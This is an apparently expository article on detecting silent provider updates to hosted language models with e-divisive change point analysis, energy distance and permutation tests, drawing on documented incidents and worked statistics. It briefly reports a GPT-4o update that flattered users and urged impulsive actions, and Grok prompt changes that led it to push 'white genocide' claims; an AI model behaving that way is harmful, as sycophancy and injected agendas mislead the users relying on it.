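# Detecting silent updates to a hosted language model with e-divisive change point analysis

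## Silent updates and what a log of queries can show

Most people who use a large language model do not run it themselves. A provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI keeps the model on its own servers, and users reach it through an app or an API, an interface that lets a program send a prompt and receive the reply. An endpoint is one named model that a provider offers in this way. The provider can change what an endpoint serves without changing its name. A silent update is a change of this kind that users are not told about. It may affect the weights (the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour), their numerical precision, the serving software, or the system prompt (the provider's standing instruction, placed before the user's prompt).

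With a dated log of queries and replies, someone outside the provider can look for silent updates by estimating when the pattern of replies changed and how many times. One way to attempt this is e-divisive, a statistical method that repeatedly splits a sequence where the observations on either side differ most.

Silent updates matter to several groups. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions developers who fear unexpected regressions in their applications, researchers who need to reproduce an experiment, and regulators who assess a system once and then assume the provider keeps serving it. Developers often tune their prompts to one model's behavior, and *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) notes that a silent update can force them to rewrite those prompts.

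OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Its tests before the launch had mostly looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A complete log of ChatGPT's replies from that week would contain three changes in under six days, and the replies from Wednesday onwards should resemble those from before the first Thursday.

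### Kinds of silent update

The GPT-4o case began with an update that changed the model's weights. OpenAI counted it among five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Each involved new post-training, in which developers adjust a trained model using example answers and rewards for preferred replies.

A system prompt is much quicker to change. xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on X, had three such incidents in 2025. In February an employee added an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). On May 14 someone made what xAI called an unauthorized modification to the prompt, and for a few hours Grok kept raising "white genocide" in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball player's statistics,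 according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). On July 7 an update to code upstream of the bot restored deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Simon Willison (2025) reproduces the lines that the Grok team held responsible, one of which described the model as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

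These episodes were so short that someone who queried Grok once a day would have caught the July change at most once, and could easily have missed the one in May. Users found the February instruction by reading the system prompt, which xAI leaves open to view, but few providers allow this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed no system prompts for their frontier systems as of November 2025. Anthropic published prompts and had committed to logging changes to them, though not for its API.

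Faults in the serving software can change a model's replies even when the weights and prompt stay the same. Anthropic had three such faults in August and early September 2025. Its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one bug from August 5 to September 4, with a growing effect from August 29, and another from August 26 to September 5. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the fuller postmortem that followed. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output. For almost two weeks, a compiler bug also interfered with the step that picks out the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explained that its evaluations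 missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

The episode also shows that a model's replies can change even when its weights do not. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic reassured users who had complained about Claude 3 that every server loads the same frozen model file and runs the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). But by the summer of 2025, Anthropic was serving Claude on three kinds of hardware, each with its own optimizations, and the problems arose in those hardware setups and in the routing.

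Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly alters its output. Chauvin and colleagues warn that some providers might quietly deploy quantized versions to save money, or redirect users to a lighter model at peak hours, but they present neither as a documented case. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. Providers can also change hardware for routine reasons. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025. Parasail's staff confirmed that they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

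*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) gives the dates of three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the first two of which overlapped. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, and on April 7 it reversed the change. This change was not silent, because the company had explained it in a dialog inside the product. On March 26 it shipped an efficiency measure meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour, but a bug made the software keep clearing it at every turn until a fix on April 10. On April 16 the company added a system prompt line that capped most final replies at 100 words, and it removed the line on April 20 after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

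The changes fell on six dates in seven weeks. Each affected a different part of the traffic, and Anthropic said that together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". The company told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the causes, and rejected the charge that it had not been transparent. It also said that its API was unaffected. If so, logs of direct API queries should show none of these changes, while logs of Claude Code sessions could show up to six.

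### What a log holds

A log is a time-ordered record of the prompts sent to an endpoint and the replies that came back. A useful entry includes the time, the model name, the full prompt, the settings and the full reply. Some endpoints also return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

The same prompt can produce different replies from an unchanged model. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the serving software converts the scores to probabilities

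$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and draws the next token at random from them. The temperature $T$ is a setting: a low value concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability $P(y \mid x)$ of the whole reply $y$ to the prompt $x$. For someone outside the company, this conditional distribution is the model.

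The scores fluctuate too, even while the model itself is unchanged. This server noise can come from other users' requests in the same processing batch or from the chip that handles the query. In August 2025 Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the returned logprobs moved around a stable average.

Now let the distribution depend on time and write it $P_t(y \mid x)$, with the settings counted as part of $x$. Let $Q_t(x)$ be the prompt mix, the distribution of the prompts sent in a given period. The replies in the log then follow

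$$R_t(y) = \sum_x Q_t(x)\, P_t(y \mid x).$$

A silent update changes $P_t$, but $R_t$ also changes when $Q_t$ does. Suppose a model answers coding questions in 400 words on average and small talk in 100. If a user's mix of the two goes from half coding questions to four-fifths, the average reply grows from 250 words to 340 without any update.

One remedy is to use probes, which are fixed prompts sent repeatedly to monitor an endpoint, such as the letter "x" once an hour. With probes, $Q_t$ is constant, so a lasting shift in the replies has to come from the provider's side. Ordinary traffic consists of queries that people or programs send for their own purposes, such as the customer questions that a shop's chatbot passes on. Using it requires no extra queries, and the logs may begin before anyone suspected a change. A shop that first had doubts about Claude in the middle of September 2025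 could no longer probe the Claude of August, but it might well have the August conversations on file. The drawback of ordinary traffic is that nobody controls the mix of prompts.

Either kind of log shows only how the model responds to the prompts in it. Chauvin and colleagues treat two endpoints as equivalent only if their replies have the same distribution for every possible prompt, which no finite log can establish. Grok's February instruction concerned sources critical of two men, so a log of cooking questions might have shown very little of its effect.

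When a fault affects only some requests, the unaffected replies dilute its effect on the log. In the worst hour of August 2025, the distribution of Claude Sonnet 4's replies was roughly $0.84\,P + 0.16\,P'$, where $P$ is the distribution of replies to correctly routed requests and $P'$ is the distribution of replies to misrouted ones. If the fault had shortened the misrouted replies by 50 words on average, the overall average would have fallen by only 8 words.

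### Change points and permutation tests

If the analyst converts each reply into a number or a vector, the log becomes a sequence of observations $z_1, \dots, z_n$. A change point is a position at which the distribution of the observations changes. If there are $k$ change points, they divide the sequence into $k+1$ segments, each with a stable distribution. The analyst does not know $k$ or the positions of the change points.

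E-divisive is an offline method, which looks for change points in a complete record. A researcher might use it to check last year's log before publishing results that depend on that log. Because the record is complete, the method can use all the observations before and after a candidate date. Online monitoring instead tests for a change as each observation arrives, which suits a company that wants an alert within the hour.

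Detecting an update is easier when its date is known, because a two-sample test can then check whether two sets of observations, such as replies from the week before a suspected update and the week after, could have come from the same distribution. In the best-known early study of changes in ChatGPT, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared two releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several months apart. According to Dima and colleagues' summary, performance improved on some tasks and worsened on others. The study made the case for continuous monitoring, but it did not have to locate the change because the versions were already known.

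A permutation test compares two samples without assuming any particular shape for their distributions. For example, an analyst can take the lengths of a probe's replies on five days before a suspected date and five days after, and compute the difference between the two averages. If nothing changed, all 252 ways to split the ten lengths into two groups of five were equally likely. The p-value is the share of those arrangements with a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. If every later reply is longer than every earlier one, only the real arrangement and the one that swaps the two groups qualify, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. With three days on each side there are only 20 arrangements, and an equally clean separation gives 0.1, which is weak evidence of a change. Longer logs have too many arrangements to check, so the analyst shuffles the observations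 at random many times and estimates the p-value from those shuffles alone. If 12 shuffles out of 1,000 give a difference at least as large as the real one, the estimate is 0.012.

The argument holds only if the observations are exchangeable when there is no change, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Ten answers from one long conversation would not be exchangeable, because each depends on what came before.

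When the date of an update is unknown, testing a hundred candidate dates at the usual 5% threshold should produce about five false alarms even if nothing changed. Dima and colleagues run many tests on different features of the same texts, and correct for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). That correction is stricter than necessary for neighbouring dates, because their samples are almost identical. E-divisive finds the largest difference over all possible splits of the real sequence and compares it with the largest difference in each shuffled sequence, so the test already corrects for searching many dates.

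### The evidence as of December 2026

A literature search found no published study that runs e-divisive on a query log from a hosted language model, though the search may have missed one.

The closest is the monitoring system of Leshin and colleagues. It sends a fixed set of prompts, in 800 short requests, and converts each reply to an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents a text. It then compares the new batch with a baseline by energy distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only if they are the same, and obtains a p-value from a permutation test. It accumulates evidence across batches, and when the evidence crosses a threshold, the latest batch becomes the new baseline. To validate the system, the researchers changed a model on their own server while the monitor ran hourly. The monitor raised an alarm at the next batch after a switch to a different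 model family, a newer version or other inference software, and after a cut from 16-bit to 8-bit precision. It took 18 batches to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

E-divisive uses the same distance and the same kind of test, so these experiments are direct evidence that both respond to real changes in a model, given fixed probes and hundreds of replies at a time. The experiments do not test how e-divisive searches a finished record for several changes.

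Other researchers don't use embeddings. Chauvin and colleagues apply a permutation test to the average logprobs of one-token replies, and can detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training on new examples). Their test requires an endpoint that returns logprobs. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the reply itself. It looks for border inputs, prompts for which two or more first tokens are nearly tied as the model's top choice, because at low temperature even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. Dima and colleagues have models write reviews and news stories, then compare features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary.

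In all four studies the researchers chose the prompts, so the claim that e-divisive would find silent updates in a log of ordinary traffic is an inference from the method's general properties and from results with probes. The updates themselves are documented. OpenAI and Anthropic have published dated accounts of their own, and xAI's statements survive in press reports. An analyst with a log from April or August 2025 could segment it without looking at the published dates, then compare the detected change points with them.

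## Turning replies into numbers that can be compared

Before running e-divisive, an analyst has to turn each logged reply into a vector, a list of numbers that has the same length for every reply. Matteson and James (2013) introduced the method for vectors of any fixed dimension in *A Nonparametric Approach for Multiple Change Point Analysis of Multivariate Data*. It uses only the distances between vectors, so it cannot detect an update that leaves the distribution of the vectors unchanged, however much data there is.

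Let $X$ and $X'$ be the vectors of two independent replies from before a change, and $Y$ and $Y'$ those of two replies from after it. The energy distance is

$$\mathcal{E}_\alpha = 2E|X-Y|^\alpha - E|X-X'|^\alpha - E|Y-Y'|^\alpha .$$

Here $|\cdot|$ is straight-line (Euclidean) distance, $E$ is the average, and the exponent $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 2. Matteson and James mostly use $\alpha = 1$. If nothing changed, the three averages are equal and cancel out. Otherwise, replies from opposite sides of the change lie further apart on average than replies from the same side.

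### The first token

The simplest option is to keep only the first token of each reply and encode it as a one-hot vector. The vector has one position for every possible token, with a 1 at the position of the returned token and 0 everywhere else. If a probe asks for a colour and the answer is always red, green or blue, "red" becomes (1, 0, 0) and "blue" becomes (0, 0, 1).

Two one-hot vectors are 0 apart if the tokens match and $\sqrt2$ apart if they differ. Write $p_i$ for the probability of token $i$ before the change and $q_i$ for its probability afterwards. Two replies from before the change match with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, so with $\alpha = 1$

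$$E|X-X'| = \sqrt2\Big(1-\sum_i p_i^2\Big), \quad E|Y-Y'| = \sqrt2\Big(1-\sum_i q_i^2\Big), \quad E|X-Y| = \sqrt2\Big(1-\sum_i p_i q_i\Big).$$

Putting these into the definition gives

$$\mathcal{E}_1 = \sqrt2\Big(\sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i q_i^2 - 2\sum_i p_i q_i\Big) = \sqrt2\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2 .$$

A different exponent only replaces $\sqrt2$ with $2^{\alpha/2}$, which rescales every comparison equally and leaves the permutation test as it was.

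Because the formula squares the differences, rare tokens have little effect on the sum. Suppose "blue" falls from 50% to 48% of answers, while "teal", which the model had never given, rises to 2%. Each contributes 0.0004 to the sum, although a new answer is much better evidence of an update. Pearson's chi-squared statistic, the standard test for category counts, divides each squared difference by the size of the category. With samples of equal size, it would give "teal" 49 times the weight of "blue".

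Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use the chi-squared statistic to check relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. Their five probes ask for a choice from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. A program sorts the replies into categories, including one for invalid replies, so a model's failure to follow the format also counts as evidence. With 50 replies to each probe, the researchers could tell 16 models apart, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The average p-value was about 0.005 for the hardest pair and below 0.001 for most others. Swapping one model for another is a bigger change than many silent updates, but sorting replies into categories would suit e-divisive well, because a probe with ten categories needs only ten dimensions.

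First tokens can miss changes that come later in the reply. For example, Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could shorten replies at busy times by making the end-of-text token more likely, which would leave the opening unchanged. They expect such cases to be rare, since most updates alter parameters that affect every token. In their work on border inputs, they also had to drop two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because the provider hides the reasoning that the models generate before answering, including the first token.

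### Logprobs

Each token in a reply is a random draw, and its logprob is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Without logprobs, an analyst needs about 2,100 replies to estimate a token probability of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.01. One reply with logprobs gives this probability directly, apart from server noise. However, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. Those endpoints returned them only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

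The tokens on this top-k list vary from one reply to the next, so Chauvin and colleagues give the vector one position for every token that appears anywhere in the data. When a token is missing from a reply's list, they fill in the lowest logprob on that list, because the true value cannot be higher. If the lowest value listed is −6.2, a missing token gets −6.2 whether its real logprob is −6.3 or −15, so the vector doesn't show any further decline below the cut-off. All the missing tokens in a reply also share one value, so random variation in the last-ranked token's logprob changes several positions at once. An analyst can limit this by dropping tokens that appear on the list only occasionally.

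Logprobs give rare tokens far more weight than one-hot vectors do. A fall in logprob from −1 to −2 cuts a token's probability from 37% to 14%. A fall from −11 to −12 moves the vector by the same distance but has almost no effect on the replies. This helps detect small changes to the model's weights, which tend to shift the scores of all tokens a little. It also means a detected change may be too small for any user to notice.

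The result also depends on whether the vector records which token each probability belongs to. On one endpoint, Chauvin and colleagues saw the tokens change while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. A vector with one position per token would show a large jump there, while a vector of probabilities sorted by size would show no change.

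### Whole replies

Treating each complete reply as a category works badly, because two long replies are almost never identical. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared several ways of measuring the difference between two sets of replies, using open models' continuations of 25 fragments of Wikipedia. As the replies were lengthened from 1 token to 50, tests based on exact matches quickly lost power (the probability of detecting a real change). A test that counted how often the same token appeared in the same position kept its power best. With an average of ten replies per prompt, its median power was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker at detecting a cut from 32-bit to 16-bit precision.

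An analyst can make a similar comparison with e-divisive by joining the one-hot vectors of all positions end to end. Two replies that differ at $h$ positions are then $\sqrt{2h}$ apart. But one extra word at the start shifts everything after it, so two nearly identical replies can be as far apart as two unrelated ones.

Measured features of the text, such as length or emotional tone, give a much shorter vector. Dima and colleagues collected 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from each of five older OpenAI models. For each text they computed the number of words, the share of words with more than six letters, the use of common verbs, a sentiment score, two measures of vocabulary variety, a readability score and four psychological scores based on word lists. They also computed its perplexity, which measures how badly another model, here GPT-2, predicts the text.

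They compared one feature at a time with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let $F_1(x)$ be the share of texts in one collection whose value is at most $x$, and $F_2(x)$ the same share in the other. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves,

$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)| .$$

To find the smallest detectable change, the researchers mixed texts from text-davinci-003 with texts from its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and compared collections in which the successor's share differed by 1 to 10 percentage points. Each collection had 22,000 texts. The table gives the percentage of pairs of collections for which the test detected a difference.

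| Feature | 10 points | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| Sentiment | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Variety of vocabulary (MTLD) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of long words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings reduced to one number | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 11,000 texts, word count still separated 97% of pairs at 3 points, but none at 2. The test failed at 1 point because replacing 1% of the texts can move the curve by at most 0.01, and with 22,000 texts on each side the test requires a gap of about 0.013.

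Word count did so well largely because the successor's texts were much longer, averaging about 284 tokens against 107 for text-davinci-003. An update that doesn't change length would not produce this signal. The share of long words reliably separated whole models but failed on every mixture.

Dima and colleagues also changed a system prompt, which is closer to the Grok incidents. They had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 fictional book reviews, then added a line to the prompt and had it write 3,000 more. The line told the model to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". Individual reviews looked normal, but average sentiment fell from 0.584 to 0.420 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the test detected the difference easily. A matching line about "the brightest and happiest LLM ever" also lowered the average, to 0.480, so a test only for an increase would have missed the change.

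Embeddings can pick up changes that nobody thought to measure, such as a new stance on a political question. An embedding model places texts with similar meanings close together, so it may be less useful when an update changes the wording but not the meaning. Yang tested several drift detectors on the embeddings of prompts in *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*. All had only moderate power to detect changes in style. The same limit could well apply to replies.

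The embedding model must also stay the same throughout. If an analyst uses a hosted embedding model and embeds each reply as it arrives, a silent update to that model will look like a change in the endpoint. Offline analysis avoids the problem, because the analyst can embed the entire log at the end with one downloaded model.

### Why some prompts reveal more than others

If a probe asks for the capital of France, the model will answer "Paris" before and after almost any update. A prompt on which the model is undecided is more informative, and Chauvin and colleagues work out by how much. Let $u_i$ be the rate at which the score of token $i$ moves as the update alters the weights. Written out for the first token, their signal-to-noise ratio at temperature $T$ is

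$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\left[\sum_i p_i u_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i u_i\Big)^2\right].$$

The bracketed term is the variance of $u_i$ when tokens are drawn with probabilities $p_i$. For a small update of size $\varepsilon$ and $n$ replies, the power of the best possible test depends only on $n\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$, so a prompt with 100 times the $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ needs a hundredth of the replies to reach the same power.

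With two possible tokens, the bracket becomes $p(1-p)(u_1-u_2)^2$. If the two are tied, $p$ is one half at every temperature, and $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is $(u_1-u_2)^2$ multiplied by 0.25 at temperature 1, by 25 at 0.1 and by 2,500 at 0.01. If one token's score is higher by 1, the multiplier is 0.20 at temperature 1 and 0.0045 at 0.1. At 0.01 it is practically zero, because the probability of the weaker token shrinks much faster than $1/T^2$ grows as the temperature falls.

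Chauvin and colleagues prove in general that, as the temperature falls to zero, sensitivity vanishes for a prompt with a single top token and grows without bound for a prompt with tied top tokens (a border input). The only exception is an update that changes all the tied scores by exactly the same amount, which almost no update does.

Exact ties are common, although in theory they should never occur because the scores are real numbers. The researchers attribute them to rounding and server noise. They find border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They have to repeat the search for each model, because a border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another.

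An update usually breaks the tie between a border input's top tokens, leaving a single top token, so the prompt will probably not reveal the next small update. An analyst who wants to count several changes in a long log therefore needs many border inputs, so that some ties survive each change. The analyst should also leave the replies from the search out of the log. The search selected those prompts because their answers varied, so some will vary less afterwards by chance, and e-divisive could report that drop as a change.

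### The cost of irrelevant dimensions

Putting logprobs, text features and a full embedding all into the vector is risky, as a simulation by Matteson and James shows. They scored the results with the Rand index, which measures agreement between an estimated segmentation and the true one. The index is the share of all pairs of observations that both segmentations place in the same segment or both place in different segments, so a score of 1 is perfect.

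Each simulated sequence had 900 observations in three equal segments. All components were independent in the outer segments, but some had a correlation of 0.9 in the middle segment. The mean and variance of every component stayed the same throughout. The researchers generated 1,000 sequences for each setting.

| Dimensions | All components change together | Only the first two change |
|---|---|---|
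| 2 | 0.967 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.642 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.645 |

The segmentation was almost perfect when the extra components shared in the change, but poor when they were pure noise. An analysis that finds no change points scores about 0.33, because a third of all pairs of observations belong to the same segment. The average would be roughly 0.645 if the analysis found both change points in half the runs and neither in the other half.

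Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, explain why distance-based tests lose power as dimensions are added. Every component contributes to the distance between two vectors, and with many components the random contributions average out, so all pairs are almost equally far apart. The energy distance then responds mainly to shifts in the means and variances of individual components. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, show that in the high-dimensional limit it detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics* (2026) still lists this loss of power as a known limit of distance-based tests.

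Even a shift in the means becomes harder to find as dimensions are added. According to Zhu and Shao, when the variances have barely changed, the test does no better than chance if the sum of the squared shifts over all $p$ components is small compared with $\sqrt{p}/\sqrt{nm}$, where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of observations on the two sides. Going from 10 dimensions to 1,000 without adding any signal therefore requires about ten times as many replies.

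An analyst with several probes can avoid some of this dilution by analysing each one separately. Miao and colleagues do this in their two-sample test, then combine the p-values with a formula in which the smallest dominate, so a few revealing probes can outweigh many uninformative ones.

### Scaling and reducing the vectors

Features measured in different units need a common scale. If the vector holds a word count and a sentiment score between −1 and 1, a difference of ten words outweighs a complete reversal of sentiment. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) reports that the usual recommendation is to subtract each variable's mean in the pooled sample and divide by its standard deviation.

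For e-divisive, the pooled sample is the entire log, including any changes in it, so one large change can hide a smaller one. If reply length normally has a standard deviation of 50 words, and an update halfway through the log makes replies 400 words longer, the pooled standard deviation rises to about 206 words. A later change of 50 words then counts as about a quarter of a unit instead of one, while random variation in the other features keeps its full size.

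Embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and Matteson and James suggest that noisy data may need dimension reduction first. A common method is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. In ordinary traffic, those directions probably reflect the subjects people ask about. A slight change of tone may lie in a direction that varies little, which the reduction would discard. A large update can also dominate the directions that are kept, so that smaller changes are lost.

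Reducing too far is also risky. In the last row of their table, Dima and colleagues compressed sentence embeddings to a single number with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. They detected nothing at 5 points or below, far worse than with a simple word count. UMAP can also stretch some distances and shrink others, a particular drawback for e-divisive, which relies on distances alone.

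Fitting a reduction on the same log need not cause false alarms if the fit ignores the dates, because it then treats every reply alike and shuffling the replies still gives a fair comparison. The permutation test is no longer fair if the analyst picks features because they differ before and after a suspected date, or tries several reductions and keeps the one with the most convincing change points.

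Fitting principal component analysis on only the first month of the log can create a false change point at the end of that month. The method picks the directions in which those replies happen to spread out, so later replies tend to spread out less along them. It is safer to fit both the scaling and the reduction on a separate set of replies, leave those replies out of the analysis, and settle both choices before looking at any results.

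## How e-divisive locates and counts change points

Once every reply is a vector, the log is a sequence $Z_1, \dots, Z_T$ in time order. (From here on, $T$ is the number of observations, not the temperature.) E-divisive looks for the position where the observations before and after it differ most, then uses a permutation test to judge whether chance could explain the difference. If the difference is significant, the method splits the sequence there and searches the pieces in the same way. It stops at the first candidate that is not significant and estimates the number of change points as the number of splits it has made.

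### Why energy distance responds to any change

Energy distance uses only averages of distances, yet no difference between two distributions can escape it. The proof, which Matteson and James take from the statisticians Gábor Székely and Maria Rizzo, uses the characteristic function

$$\phi_X(t) = E\big[e^{i\,t\cdot X}\big],$$

which records the average cosine and sine of $t\cdot X$ for every vector $t$. Two distributions with the same characteristic function are the same distribution. One way to measure how far apart they are is therefore

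$$\int |\phi_X(t)-\phi_Y(t)|^2\, w(t)\,dt ,$$

where the weight $w(t)$ is positive. The integrand is never negative, so the integral can be zero only if the two functions agree everywhere.

For vectors of dimension $d$, the weight is

$$w(t) = \frac{1}{C\,|t|^{d+\alpha}}, \qquad C = \int \frac{1-\cos t_1}{|t|^{d+\alpha}}\,dt ,$$

where $t_1$ is the first coordinate of $t$. With $X'$ and $Y'$ as independent copies of $X$ and $Y$, expanding the square gives

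$$|\phi_X-\phi_Y|^2 = 2E[1-\cos t\cdot(X-Y)] - E[1-\cos t\cdot(X-X')] - E[1-\cos t\cdot(Y-Y')] .$$

The constant $C$ makes the weighted integral of $1-\cos(t\cdot x)$ equal to $|x|^\alpha$. Integrating term by term therefore replaces each bracket with the matching distance raised to the power $\alpha$, which gives the energy distance $\mathcal{E}_\alpha$ from the previous section. The analyst can compute $\mathcal{E}_\alpha$ directly from the distances between replies, without evaluating the integral.

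$\alpha$ must lie between 0 and 2 because the integral diverges for large $t$ at $\alpha = 0$ and near $t = 0$ at $\alpha = 2$. The formula with distances can still be computed at $\alpha = 2$, but it reduces to $2|EX-EY|^2$ and detects only a difference in means. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* notes that, under some technical assumptions, no other choice of weight makes the measure invariant to rotation and scale.

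If each reply is a single number and $\alpha=1$, there is a simpler picture. Let $F_X(x)$ and $F_Y(x)$ be the shares of replies with a value of at most $x$. According to *Neural Generative Distributional Regression* (2026), the energy distance is then

$$\mathcal{E}_1 = 2\int \big(F_X(x)-F_Y(x)\big)^2\,dx .$$

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only the largest gap between these two curves. Energy distance adds up the squared gap across the whole range of values, so it also reflects how far the values have moved.

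Logs often contain mixtures, and energy distance handles them neatly. Suppose a share $a$ of the replies in one sample comes from distribution $F_1$ and the rest from $F_2$, while in another sample the share from $F_1$ is $b$. The characteristic function of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, so the difference between the two samples' functions is $(a-b)(\phi_{F_1}-\phi_{F_2})$. Squaring it gives a result that Ratnasingam (2026), in *Single Change-Point Detection via Energy Distance with Application to Genomic Data*, states as a lemma:

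$$\mathcal{E}(P_a,P_b) = (a-b)^2\,\mathcal{E}(F_1,F_2) .$$

In the hour when Anthropic's routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, the energy distance between all replies and normal ones was therefore only $0.16^2$, or about 2.6%, of the distance between misrouted and normal replies.

### From a distance to a test statistic

The true distributions are unknown, so the analyst estimates energy distance from the observations. With $m$ observations $X_1,\dots,X_m$ before a split and $n$ observations $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ after it, the estimate is

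$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}|X_i-Y_j|^\alpha - \binom{m}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<k}|X_i-X_k|^\alpha - \binom{n}{2}^{-1}\sum_{j<k}|Y_j-Y_k|^\alpha .$$

Each term is an average over pairs of different observations. If nothing changed, the estimate averages zero, so it is negative about as often as it is positive, although the true distance is never negative.

Small samples produce large estimates by luck. When nothing has changed, the estimate typically fluctuates by an amount proportional to $1/m + 1/n$, so Matteson and James multiply by the reciprocal:

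$$\hat{Q} = \frac{mn}{m+n}\,\hat{\mathcal{E}} .$$

In a sequence of 100 observations, this factor is 25 for a split in the middle and 1.96 for a split after the second observation. The split after the second observation must therefore have a difference almost 13 times as large to get the same score.

Take the sequence 0, 1, 0, 5, 6, 5, with $\alpha=1$ and at least two observations on each side. There are three possible splits.

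| Split after | Twice the average distance across | Average within, before | Average within, after | Factor | $\hat{Q}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second value | 7.5 | 1 | 3 | 8/6 | 4.67 |
| Third value | 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 9/6 | 13 |
| Fourth value | 8 | 2.67 | 1 | 8/6 | 5.78 |

For the split after the third value, the nine distances between the two halves add up to 45, an average of 5. Within each half, the three distances are 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. This gives $\hat{\mathcal{E}} = 10 - 0.67 - 0.67 = 8.67$, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 13.

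The other splits score less because one side mixes the two kinds of value. In a long sequence, the mixture formula predicts how quickly the score falls away from the true position. If the only change comes after a fraction $c$ of the record, and $\Delta$ is the energy distance between the two distributions, then for a split at fraction $g$

$$\frac{\hat{Q}}{T} \;\to\; \begin{cases} \Delta\,(1-c)^2\,\dfrac{g}{1-g}, & g\le c,\\[2ex] \Delta\,c^2\,\dfrac{1-g}{g}, & g\ge c. \end{cases}$$

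Ratnasingam shows that this curve rises until $c$ and falls after it. In a 90-day log with the same number of replies each day and an update after day 60, the peak is $0.222\Delta$, and a split at day 45 scores half that.

To test whether 13 is significant, the analyst compares it with the best score in every reordering of the six values. Because 0 and 5 each appear twice, there are $6!/(2!\,2!) = 180$ distinct orderings. A score of 13 requires the three small values to be together at one end and the three large values at the other. Each group has three possible orders, and either group can come first, which makes 18 orderings. The exact p-value is 18/180, or 0.1, so the change is not significant at the 5% level even though it looks obvious.

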